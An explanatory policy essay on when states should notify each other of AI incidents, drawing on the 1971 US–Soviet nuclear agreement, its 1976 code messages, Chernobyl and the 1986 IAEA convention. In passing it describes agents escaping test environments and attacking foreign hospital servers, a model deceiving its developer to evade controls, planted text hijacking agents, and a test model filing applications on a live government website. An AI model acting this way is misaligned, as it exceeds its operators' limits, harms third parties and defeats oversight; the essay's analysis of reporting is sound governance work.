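# When to report an AI incident to another state: deadlines, interim reports and updates for fast and slow incidents

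## What makes a notice of an AI incident timely

Incident notification between states means one government telling another about an accident or dangerous event that may affect it. States have accepted duties to do this for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and a 1971 agreement obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other "immediately" of a possible nuclear detonation. Since September 2026 the United States and China have been working on a channel for AI incidents. An AI accord is any agreement between states that includes duties to tell each other about such incidents. How quickly a notice must arrive under an accord depends on what the receiving government needs it for and on what causes delay before it is sent.

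### Agents, frontier models and incidents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and enough freedom to take a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents consist of a model plus ordinary software around it, and a large system may run many agents at once. That is roughly the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of the more common "AI". A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

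There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines it as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare this with the laws now in force and find that the EU's AI Act also mostly requires harm, while California's SB 53 also covers one case without harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. If the agent only came close, they call it a near-miss.

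The definition of an incident affects when a firm can report it. Under a harm-based definition, the firm has to wait until harm has happened and someone has traced it back to the model. Often the firm cannot see that harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may see a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave its servers but not what the thief does with them. A control-based definition avoids that wait but can cause a different one. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if an outsider caused it, for example by planting text that the agent takes for a command. A firm applying the definition strictly therefore first has to find out whether its agent acted without instruction or an outsider caused the action, and its investigators may not learn this until the end of their work.

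### Why one state would tell another

If an AI agent under test in California starts breaking into servers in Shanghai, the defenders see hostile traffic from American machines and cannot tell from it whether an American official ordered the intrusion. Their government may mistake the accident for an attack and respond as if it were one. Most official discussion of a channel between the two countries reflects this worry. In a speech quoted in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue with China aims to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants a secure line, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to keep an AI malfunction from growing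 into a security crisis.

A notice also lets the other side protect itself. If the notice lists the systems the agent touched, the other side's agencies can block addresses, cancel stolen passwords and warn likely targets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that he expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy. His example was a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident.

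A timely notice also leaves time for joint containment, since no single government can switch off every copy of a model running on machines in several countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to AI systems that escape human control, lists its lack of discussion of international coordination among its main limitations, because incidents with distributed copies would almost certainly cross borders.

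A notice is timely if it arrives while the receiving government can still use it, so the deadline depends on the notice's purpose. Containment may require a notice within minutes, before copies of the agent spread. For the government to protect itself, the notice must arrive before the agent reaches its next target. A notice that comes too late for containment can still prevent the government from misreading the incident and retaliating, if it arrives before the government decides how to respond. That decision may take days.

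### The stages of an incident and the sum of delays

An incident begins with its first event, for instance when an agent leaves its test environment. Detection comes when a monitor or a person first picks up a sign that something is wrong. Recognition comes later, when the responsible firm or government concludes that the event is a reportable incident and that the incident is its own. Somebody then sends the first notice, based on incomplete facts, that something has happened or may be happening. Interim reports give a fuller account while the incident is still open, at fixed intervals or when facts change. The final report closes the incident and describes its cause, its effects and the response.

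The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them. The end date, for example, might be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also observe that some facts, such as the number of people harmed, are hard to assess when a firm first reports and may belong in a follow-up. The main reason to separate the first notice from later reports is that a sender who has to supply everything at once will wait until everything is known.

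News of an incident normally travels from the firm to its own government and from there to the other government. This path is the reporting chain. The time before the other government knows is a sum of five terms:

delay = detection time + recognition time + firm-to-government time + government decision time + transmission time

Detection time depends on which safeguard catches the event. Sidhu and colleagues explain that AI providers screen inputs and outputs in real time, pass suspicious cases to slower and more thorough classifiers, and periodically review collected logs. When real-time screening catches an event, it does so within seconds, but an event found only in a log review may be weeks old.

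Recognition time depends on how quickly staff can make sense of an alert. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that firms set their indicators and severity scores in advance and run drills, both of which should shorten recognition time.

How quickly a firm tells its government about an incident depends on domestic rules, which are thin in the United States. Federal law does not specifically require AI firms to report safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin stress in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They argue that this problem is more pressing than the hotline, since firms do not now supply the information it would carry. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a process for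 doing so. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic reporting systems and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Monday, an AI agent under test at a firm in country A escapes its test environment and starts probing hospital servers in country B. If the two countries have no direct line, the notice to country B goes through an embassy.

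| Term | What fills the time | Hours | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody looks at the network logs until the evening | 18 | Monday 20:00 |
| Recognition | Engineers suspect a faulty test, then trace the traffic to their own agent | 30 | Wednesday 02:00 |
| Firm to government | Lawyers review the facts and look for the right office | 20 | Wednesday 22:00 |
| Government decision | Several agencies argue over whether to tell country B | 27 | Friday 01:00 |
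| Transmission | The embassy translates and delivers the message | 5 | Friday 06:00 |

Country B learns of the incident after 100 hours. If the two governments had a direct line that delivered the message in six minutes, the notice would arrive at 01:06 on Friday, after 95.1 hours. That saves a little under 5 percent and leaves the first four terms unchanged. Halving the recognition time would save 15 hours, about three times as much. If the hospitals' own staff spotted the probing at 14:00 on Tuesday, country B faced an unexplained intrusion from country A for 64 hours, and the direct line would have cut that to 59.

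The terms can overlap. If the firm calls its government at the first alert, the two can investigate together, and the total delay is shorter than the sum. An agreement that sets up a line can also authorize a named officer to send a first notice without calling a meeting, which would shorten the government's decision time. Without that standing instruction, the message would still wait in the capital for a decision. The US–China channel's arrangements on this point are still unclear. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

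### Machine-speed, slow-developing and late-discovered incidents

In a machine-speed incident, the main effects occur faster than people can recognise it and decide to report it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may outpace human responders. If an agent does all its damage in forty seconds, detection may take no longer than that because the effects are conspicuous. Most of the time before notice is then spent on the government's decision, followed closely by recognition if the source is unclear. No reporting chain that includes people can act within forty seconds, so automatic controls have to contain the incident by blocking or terminating the agent. The notice can still prevent the other government from misreading the incident, since that government also deliberates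 at human speed.

A slow-developing incident builds up over days or weeks with no clear beginning. Recognition time makes up most of the delay before notice. Someone can see the signs early, but each is too small to report, and the firm needs a long time to conclude that they are connected. Gomez and colleagues tested ten documented incidents against escalation criteria they had built from AI law and from older regimes in health and finance. The criteria worked reliably for severe events with a distinct onset and a clear AI cause. They worked less well for harms that accumulate from many minor cases, and worst for "standing conditions", which are low-level harms across a large population that have no onset. Ten cases is a small sample and the classifications involved judgement, but the difficulty is clear regardless, because recognition time is counted from the beginning of an incident and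 standing conditions have none.

In a late-discovered incident, one that was over or well under way before anyone responsible noticed it, detection accounts for most of the delay before notice. Automatic monitors often miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent. Faults in a cloud service differ from agents escaping a test, so the figure is only a rough guide. Agents acting on someone else's systems are probably harder to spot, because the victim holds part of the evidence.

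From outside, a long delay looks much the same whichever stage caused it. According to Hoefer, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Those dates alone do not show how much of the delay was spent detecting the incident and how much was spent deciding what to say. To tell whether its counterpart was slow or unlucky, a government needs the date of each stage.

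An incident can also belong to two kinds at once. A break-in that lasts forty seconds and goes unnoticed for two months happened at machine speed, but for setting a deadline it counts as late-discovered, because nearly all of the delay comes from detecting it.

### Where to start counting

A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. A 24-hour deadline could run from when the incident begins, when it is detected or when it is recognized. In the invented case, counting from the beginning makes the notice due at 02:00 on Tuesday, six hours after the first alert and a full day before the firm recognizes the agent as its own. Counting from detection makes it due at 20:00 on Tuesday, still six hours before recognition. Counting from recognition makes it due at 02:00 on Thursday. The notice by embassy misses even that deadline by 28 hours.

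Running the deadline from the start of the incident has the advantage that the state where the firm is based bears the consequences of poor monitoring. But a government that learns in October of an incident that happened in August is already in breach, and so has a reason to keep quiet. The parties would also have to agree on a start date for slow-developing incidents, which may not have a definite one.

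If the deadline runs from detection, the sender has to report events it does not yet understand. That works when another state might misread the incident, because even "this may be ours, we are looking" is useful then. But monitors at a large provider raise so many alerts that people must sort them to learn which are real, and if a state passed on every alert, others would soon ignore its notices. A firm that monitors less also detects fewer incidents, and it has no duty to report an incident until it detects it.

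A deadline that runs from recognition of the incident gives the sender time to say something useful, and a firm can fairly be held to it. But recognition happens inside an organisation, where the other state cannot observe it and a cautious legal department can delay it. If a firm never concludes that a slow-developing problem is an incident, the deadline never begins to run.

Timeliness also depends on whose recognition of the incident starts the deadline. An accord binds governments, so it may well count from the moment the sending government recognises the incident. In the invented case, the duty would then not cover the first 68 hours. The government of country A hears from the firm on Wednesday night and concludes at 01:00 on Friday that it has a reportable incident. It then notifies country B through its embassy, meeting a 24-hour deadline with 19 hours to spare, although country B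 has waited 100 hours. An accord that counts this way has to shorten those 68 hours by some other method, in practice a reporting duty on firms in each country's own law.

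## The 1971 US–Soviet agreement and its demand for immediate notice

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each country to notify the other "immediately" but sets no deadline in hours, so its drafters never had to decide when a deadline would begin. It is still probably the closest precedent for a US–China agreement on AI incidents, because it bound two hostile powers that each feared the other would mistake an accident for an attack.

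The United States and the Soviet Union had worried for years about war starting by mistake. A US working paper of December 1962 dealt with war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication, and it led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to the Stanley Center (2020), an American peace and security organisation, the paper warned that governments can see provocation where none was intended and can mistake an unauthorised act for a deliberate one. President Kennedy hoped a direct line would help prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings" in a crisis.

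Negotiators returned to the subject during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the official narrative printed with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), one working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another with improving the hotline. The two governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September 1971, and both took effect that day.

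### What each article requires

Under Article 1, each government must maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, as far as it thinks necessary. This duty is ongoing and has no deadline.

The main duty to notify is in Article 2. It requires the parties to notify "each other" immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation" of a nuclear weapon, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. This is a low bar, because the detonation need only be possible and the incident may be unexplained. On a natural reading, a government that detects a blast it cannot account for must report it even if the weapon may not be its own. An AI firm can lose a day or more working out whether its own system is involved, as the engineers did in the invented case of the hospital servers. Article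 2 also requires the government whose weapon is involved to try immediately to render it harmless or destroy it without damage.

Article 3 also requires each side to tell the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The same condition about a risk of war applies.

Article 4 requires each side to notify the other "in advance" of planned missile launches that will leave its national territory in the other's direction, but it does not say how far in advance. The two governments later agreed on at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988).

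Article 5 sets a looser rule for other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each government agrees to act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. Each "may" inform the other or ask it for information when it believes this would help avert nuclear war.

Article 6 makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages and lets the parties choose any channel for other messages, depending on their urgency. Article 7 provides for consultations, "as mutually agreed", on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments.

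The 1971 agreement requires immediate notice but sets no deadline in hours and no point from which to count one. After sending a notice, a government does not have to send an interim report, an update when the facts change or a final report, whereas the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires a state to supplement its first notice. The government that receives a notice does not have to acknowledge it.

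### The code messages of 1976

Five years later the two governments filled some of these gaps, apparently in secret. On 30 September 1976 their representatives signed a protocol in Geneva on sending the immediate notifications, and it took effect in March 1977. The public may not have known about the protocol at all until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

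The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a paper for the White House on how the hotline worked, has a copy of the protocol attached. The protocol was meant to cut transmission time. In each of six situations, the sender transmits only the code word ATOM and a number that stands for a full text the receiver already holds.

| Message | Situation | How the full text ends | What the receiver owes |
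|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible detonation | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information | Urgent information |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information | Urgent information |
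| ATOM 444 | Failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, which has strayed or may stray abroad | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |
| ATOM 555 | Unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender might misinterpret the other side | Asks for urgent clarification, promises more information | Urgent information |
| ATOM 666 | Unexplained nuclear incident in which the other side might misinterpret the sender | Details will follow | Information, as it thinks necessary |

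These messages are first notices, written years before anyone needs them. Each one commits the sender to a follow-up, which the 1971 text does not require, but the protocol sets no interval for it. The three messages that contain a question also oblige the receiver to urgently send any relevant information it has. Neither document contains anything closer to a duty to acknowledge.

The Pentagon paper shows how much time the codes could save. Every outgoing American message needed the President's approval, and the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre had to check with the White House that the text was authentic. A message of two or three sentences could still reach Moscow within five minutes. But each side wrote in its own language, and translating an official message had taken about ten minutes on average, so a short notice in ordinary prose would probably take about fifteen minutes.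 The codes removed the need to draft or translate a message, because officials only had to choose a number.

The two sides also prepared to receive notices. A Pentagon notification list held by the National Security Archive (1977) provides for a special conference call whenever either country reports an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launch or detonation, and staff must reach the national security adviser or his deputy first. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon sent a test message over the line every even hour and the Soviets sent one back every odd hour. These tests showed each side that a notice would get through, though they could not prove that anyone in authority had read a given notice.

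### Why the drafters could do without a number

The official narrative describes what the two governments feared, such as a technical malfunction or a misinterpreted incident, but gives no reason for choosing "immediately" over a numerical deadline. The circumstances explain much of that choice.

A nuclear detonation is sudden and hard to miss, so detection takes almost no time. Recognition is also quick because Article 2 covers unexplained incidents. The weapons belong to the state, so a report goes up a military chain of command, with no private firm involved, no lawyers reviewing the facts and no need to find the right office. Only two of the five parts of the delay before an AI notice arrives are significant in the nuclear case, the government's decision and the transmission, and the protocol shortened both.

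Missile flight times ruled out a deadline in hours. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that American systems of the period could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning from satellites, about 15 from the older radars, and only three to seven for missiles fired from submarines off the coast. In October 1979 a false report of a submarine launch near Oregon left Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A one-hour deadline would have let a government lawfully stay silent until after its stray missile had landed. A three-minute deadline would have been about right for the danger but impossible to guarantee, because the President's approval was also needed. Requiring notice "immediately" meant as fast as humanly possible, without setting a figure that one side would sooner or later miss.

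### The false alarm of November 1979

It is hard to tell from the public record whether either government ever sent one of the code messages. The Pentagon paper notes that presidents had kept their uses of the hotline secret, except for the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Both governments certainly had occasion to consider sending a message. A working paper by Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, confirms that there were accidents in the Soviet arsenal, and the United States had a series of false alarms.

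The best documented alarm came on 9 November 1979, when NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported 250 Soviet missiles on their way, then 2,200. According to Robert Gates, a later CIA director whose account the National Security Archive reproduces, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President aboard. All commands confirmed in less than six minutes that the data were false, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies nineteen days later.

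Moscow seems to have learned of the episode from American newspapers. On 13 or 14 November (American documents differ), the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". He worried most about press reports that nobody had told the top American leaders. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom advised Brzezinski that the message was the start of a propaganda campaign and called for a sharp reply. Washington answered on 4 December, 25 days after the alarm, and called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

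It is debatable whether the United States broke the agreement. Article 3 covers unidentified objects, and there were none, only false data. The alarm lasted six minutes, too short to create much risk of war by the proviso's standard. But American aircraft had taken off in response to an imaginary Soviet attack, and Soviet observers might have misread that. A Soviet lawyer could have invoked the Article 5 undertaking to reduce misinterpretation, though an American lawyer would have answered that no weapon was involved, so there was no "nuclear incident". The cable to the allies does not mention the 1971 agreement.

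Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the two June alerts on a failed 46-cent chip that put the digit 2 into messages meant to report zero missiles. Reporters asked officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. One official replied only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. Again it was the Soviet side that raised the matter, first through its foreign minister and then through its ambassador, who asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about it. Muskie told him that human judgement removed the danger of war.

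These episodes are weak evidence of how the agreement would have worked after a real detonation, the case it was mainly written for. They are better evidence of how it worked in ambiguous cases, where something had gone wrong on one side and turned out to be harmless, but the other side would still have liked to know. In those cases the agreement appears to have produced nothing on its own. The hotline may have been too drastic a channel for such news, since the Pentagon expected any message on it to get the General Secretary's immediate attention. Article 6 allowed slower channels for less urgent messages but set no deadline, and the delay reached 25 days.

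### "Immediately" and AI incidents

The word "immediately" fits machine-speed incidents best, because a notice then mainly serves to prevent a misreading, much as in 1971. An accord could copy almost all of the 1976 method, with a handful of coded messages for situations such as "an agent from our territory is acting on your systems without instruction" or "we see hostile automated traffic from your territory, please clarify". The method kept a human approval and still reached five minutes, because nobody had to compose or translate anything. However, a government can send such a message only after its own firm has reported the incident, so even a notice sent immediately after that report can be a day late.

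When an incident is discovered late, "immediately" is ambiguous because it does not specify which event the notice must follow. In the invented case, country B received its notice at 06:00 on Friday. That was 100 hours after the agent escaped, 82 hours after the first alert, 52 hours after the firm recognised the agent as its own, 32 hours after the firm told its government, and five hours after the government decided to send the notice. Country A can reasonably call the notice immediate because it was sent within five hours of the decision, while country B can reasonably call it four days late. For a nuclear detonation, all five figures would be close together and the ambiguity would hardly matter.

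"Immediately" is hard to apply to slow-developing incidents because they have no clear moment at which the duty to notify begins. If harm builds up through hundreds of minor events, either no single event triggers the duty or all of them do. Article 2 avoids this problem by covering only incidents that could lead to nuclear war. AI has no agreed threshold like this yet. Without one, a government that applied "immediately" strictly would have to report every alert, while a looser reading would leave it with no clear date on which to start reporting.

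### An open word or a fixed number

There is a decent case for keeping "immediately" anyway. Under a 24-hour rule, an official who understands the incident after one hour can lawfully keep quiet for 23 more, and cautious officials will. "Immediately" does not allow that delay. It also adjusts to the event, since a few hours might be quick for a leaked model but far too slow for an attack on a power grid. Negotiators who cannot foresee what AI incidents will look like in three years might reasonably distrust any number they pick now. When the two governments wanted faster notices in 1976, they shortened the message and kept the word "immediately".

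Nobody can show a breach of "immediately", as the five figures for the same notice make clear. The vagueness also hurts honest senders. A government that takes 20 hours to report a confused incident has no standard to point to when its rival accuses it of concealment, whereas under a 24-hour rule it would be on time. A fixed deadline also helps officials who want to send the notice. In the invented case, several agencies argued for 27 hours over whether to tell country B. With a deadline, someone in the room could have said that the argument had to end by a certain hour. A duty to notify "immediately" is equally strong throughout the meeting, so it doesn't force a decision at any particular moment.

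Under an AI accord, the news has to come from private companies. The superpowers could order their own officers to report at once and punish those who did not, but a legislature that wants to fine a company for reporting late will generally need to define what counts as late.

A deadline in hours needs a starting point, as the history of Article 4 suggests. Its phrase "in advance" was eventually given a number, and both sides can fix a launch date without argument. Article 2's demand for immediate notice was given no number in 1976. An AI accord should probably require notice immediately and in any case within a set number of hours from a defined starting point. The risk is that states would come to treat the outer limit as the normal time to report. But routinely reporting at 24 hours would still be an improvement on 25 days, and a government that knew at once and waited would be in breach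 of the duty to report immediately.

### Asking as well as telling

The permissive part of Article 5, under which a government may inform the other side or ask it for information, adds little as a rule for reporting AI incidents. It may seem to suit slow and ambiguous events, since it requires no classification or threshold and can cover something that merely looks odd. But a government can always volunteer information, and a clause that lets it do so when warranted "in its view" also lets it stay silent without breaching the agreement. In 1987 the two governments put a similar clause in the protocol for their new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, printed by the United Nations, under which each may send extra messages "at its own discretion" as a sign of good will. Such clauses perhaps make it a little easier for an official to speak without seeming to confess, but the events of 1979 and 1980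 do not suggest that they change much.

The right to ask is more useful because an agent's effects often show up first on the victim's machines, so the victim's government may have reason to ask before the sender's government knows anything. In the invented case, the hospitals in country B noticed the probing at 14:00 on Tuesday. A question sent then would have reached country A twelve hours before the firm traced the agent and 32 hours before it called its government. The question would also have included the addresses and times the engineers were missing, which might well have shortened their search.

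Article 5 alone does not oblige a state to answer the other's questions. The 1976 protocol does so for questions sent under the code ATOM 555, which require the receiver to urgently send the information it has. Brezhnev's 1979 protest came through an ambassador rather than in code, so that duty presumably did not apply, and he waited about three weeks for a hostile reply. An AI accord that copied Article 5 without the protocol would leave a state asking questions in much the same position.

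Even with the duty to answer, two drawbacks would remain. A government that asks about an intrusion reveals what it can detect, so some agencies will prefer to keep watching without asking. The duty also covers only the information a government has "at its disposal", which in 1976 meant whatever the armed forces knew about their own weapons. A government asked about a stray AI agent might truthfully answer within the hour that it had nothing, because the logs were on a company's servers and no law required the company to hand them over.

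## Chernobyl and the 1986 convention on early notification

The 1971 duty to give immediate notice covered nuclear weapons and bound only two governments. When a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, no general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell the countries downwind. The Soviet government made its first public statement about 68 hours later, and by then Sweden had largely worked out what had happened. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident and to keep reporting until the emergency ends.

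### The first 68 hours

The reactor exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday 26 April. The table gives every event in Swedish time, which was two hours behind Moscow time.

| Swedish time | Event | Hours after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 25 April, 23:23 | The reactor explodes | 0 |
| Sunday 27 April, hour unknown | Radiation starts to rise at some Swedish measuring stations | 25 to 49 |
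| Sunday 27 April, 12:00 | Soviet authorities begin to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant | 37 |
| Monday 28 April, just before 07:00 | A gate monitor sounds at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden | 56 |
| Monday, about 10:00 | The Swedish radiation authority hears of it | 59 |
| Monday, about 13:00 | Swedish defence researchers trace the release to the Soviet Union | 62 |
| Monday, between 18:00 and 20:00 | Soviet radio broadcasts a short statement | 67 to 69 |

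The last row is a range because *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, puts the broadcast at 20:00 without naming a time zone.

Sweden had its own detection delay. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), some of the country's 25 continuously recording radiation stations registered the rise on Sunday, but the institute began collecting their data systematically only on Monday morning, after Forsmark had raised the alarm. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* reports that Forsmark's monitor, which was there to check the plant's staff, detected contamination on an employee's shoes.

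The managers at Forsmark then had to work out whether the leak was theirs. They sent most of the staff away (about 800 people according to Kyiv Post, about 600 according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*). At 12:15 the defence researchers still understood that Forsmark was the presumed source. They analysed an air filter from Stockholm and found a mix of radioactive substances that only a reactor accident could explain. Weather data showed that the air had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00 the researchers had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

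The Soviet statement, which UPI (1986) reproduced, said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, people were receiving aid and a government commission was at work. It did not say when the accident happened, whether radioactive material was still escaping or where the wind was carrying it. The statement was broadcast as news, so foreign governments had to pick it up from the radio. The White House said that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

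Part of the Soviet delay was slow recognition, because managers at the plant at first believed that the reactor was intact. But the government must have known the accident was serious by the time it evacuated nearly 50,000 people from Pripyat, 37 hours after the accident. It spent the remaining 30 hours or so deciding whether to disclose the accident, and a faster telephone line would not have shortened that part of the delay.

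### What the neighbours could have done with the time

Sweden would have gained little from an early notice. The radiation institute judged that the dose from the passing cloud was negligible, never thought iodine tablets necessary and did not advise anyone to stay indoors. Most of the dose came from radioactive caesium that rain had washed onto the ground, which a notice could not have prevented. The measures that worked concerned food. Farmers kept dairy cows in their sheds, and the institute told people to avoid rainwater and leafy plants such as parsley and nettles. The two-day delay did little harm because the outdoor grazing season had barely begun, but it would have mattered more in June.

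If Sweden had been notified on Saturday morning, it would have had perhaps a day before the first contaminated air arrived. It could have kept cows indoors beforehand, read its measuring stations on Sunday and warned the workers who change air filters in hospitals. The Forsmark nuclear plant would not have sent its staff away in the mistaken belief that the plant was leaking.

The delay in notification did more harm in countries closer to the plant. Iodine tablets fill the thyroid with harmless iodine before the radioactive kind arrives, and they protect far less if taken a day late. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April and eventually reached about ten million of them. A notice on 26 April might have let it start before the cloud came. The delay caused some confusion in one neighbour but deprived another of its best chance to protect children, which is a reason to set a deadline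 by the needs of the most exposed recipient.

### What the convention requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and safeguards, adopted the convention at a special session that ended on 26 September 1986. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway agreed to be bound by it the same day (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986), and only three states were needed for it to take effect. The convention took effect on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

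Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) defines which accidents trigger the duty to notify. An accident counts if it releases radioactive material or is likely to, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could be significant for another state's radiological safety. A state can therefore have to notify others before anything has escaped. The article covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and several other civilian uses. It also covers accidents at private companies, since it applies to anyone under the state's jurisdiction or control. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, and Article 3 says only that states "may" report accidents that Article 1 does not cover.

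Under Article 2, the state must first "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected that there has been an accident, what kind it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" send the information that would help those countries limit the harm. The first notice has only four facts, which a duty officer could dictate in a minute. Moscow had all four on the Saturday morning, though perhaps not a correct idea of how bad the accident was.

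Article 5 lists what the fuller account must contain, including the cause, the make-up and quantity of the release, the weather, monitoring results, the protective measures under way and a forecast of how the release will behave. A state cannot use this long list as an excuse for delay, because it owes only the data "as then available" and may give an "assumed or established" cause. It can therefore send a guess and label it as one.

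The second paragraph of Article 5 requires the state to send further relevant information "at appropriate intervals", including on the "foreseeable or actual termination" of the emergency. A single notice would not have been enough for Chernobyl. The damaged reactor went on releasing radioactive material for about ten days, and a second contaminated cloud reached Sweden around 9 May, which no notice sent on 26 April could have described. The required forecast of when the emergency will end helps the receiving state decide how long to keep its own measures in place.

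Article 6 requires a state that is providing information to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more. Read literally, this duty falls only on a state that has already started to report. On the afternoon of 28 April, Sweden and its neighbours were searching for a source, and Moscow had sent them nothing. Had the convention been in force, Moscow would have breached Article 2, but a lawyer could have argued that Article 6 did not yet require it to answer questions. The 1976 code messages created a stronger duty to reply, because a state had to answer whenever it was asked.

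None of these articles sets a deadline in hours or defines when the time for reporting starts. "Forthwith" has the same weakness as "immediately", and a state could also excuse a late report by claiming that it had not expected the release to cross a border. A dispute between states over this can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins the convention.

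### How the IAEA makes the words usable

Article 7 requires every state to name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contact points. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives messages on standard forms through a protected website, checks that they are genuine and passes them to other governments. The forms have fields for much the same facts that Article 5 lists.

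Set fields in a report can prevent misunderstanding. In 1986 Swedish organisations published their measurements in rem, rad, gray, sievert and becquerel, and some reported activity while others reported dose. The radiation institute found that this made consistent figures look contradictory. It also found that it lost credibility when it revised its early estimates as data came in, although the revisions were correct. This problem will be worse for a state that sends interim reports to a suspicious rival. A form that separates estimates from confirmed facts and marks which entries have changed since the last report would probably help.

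For reactors, the IAEA's safety standards also supply a starting point for timing a state's notice, which the treaty lacks. They sort emergencies into classes, from an alert up to a general emergency, in which people outside the plant may need urgent protection. Operators decide beforehand which instrument readings belong to which class, so they can recognize an emergency by comparing a reading with a list. IAEA planning guidance suggests about 15 minutes for a large reactor to classify an emergency and about 30 to warn local authorities. Both figures apply to domestic reporting, before any foreign government is involved. Other states can ask how long notice took after the plant declared a class.

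### Fukushima in 2011

The earthquake off Japan struck at 14:46 local time on 11 March 2011. The tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant within the hour, and at 16:45 the operator told the government that it could no longer be sure of cooling two reactors. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. By about 21:00 the IAEA had announced that Japan had informed it of a heightened alert at the plant. The IAEA therefore knew within about two hours of the declaration and about six hours of the earthquake, possibly sooner.

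That is much shorter than 68 hours, but the convention doesn't account for all of the improvement. People around the world were watching the tsunami on television, and Japan had little to gain from staying silent.

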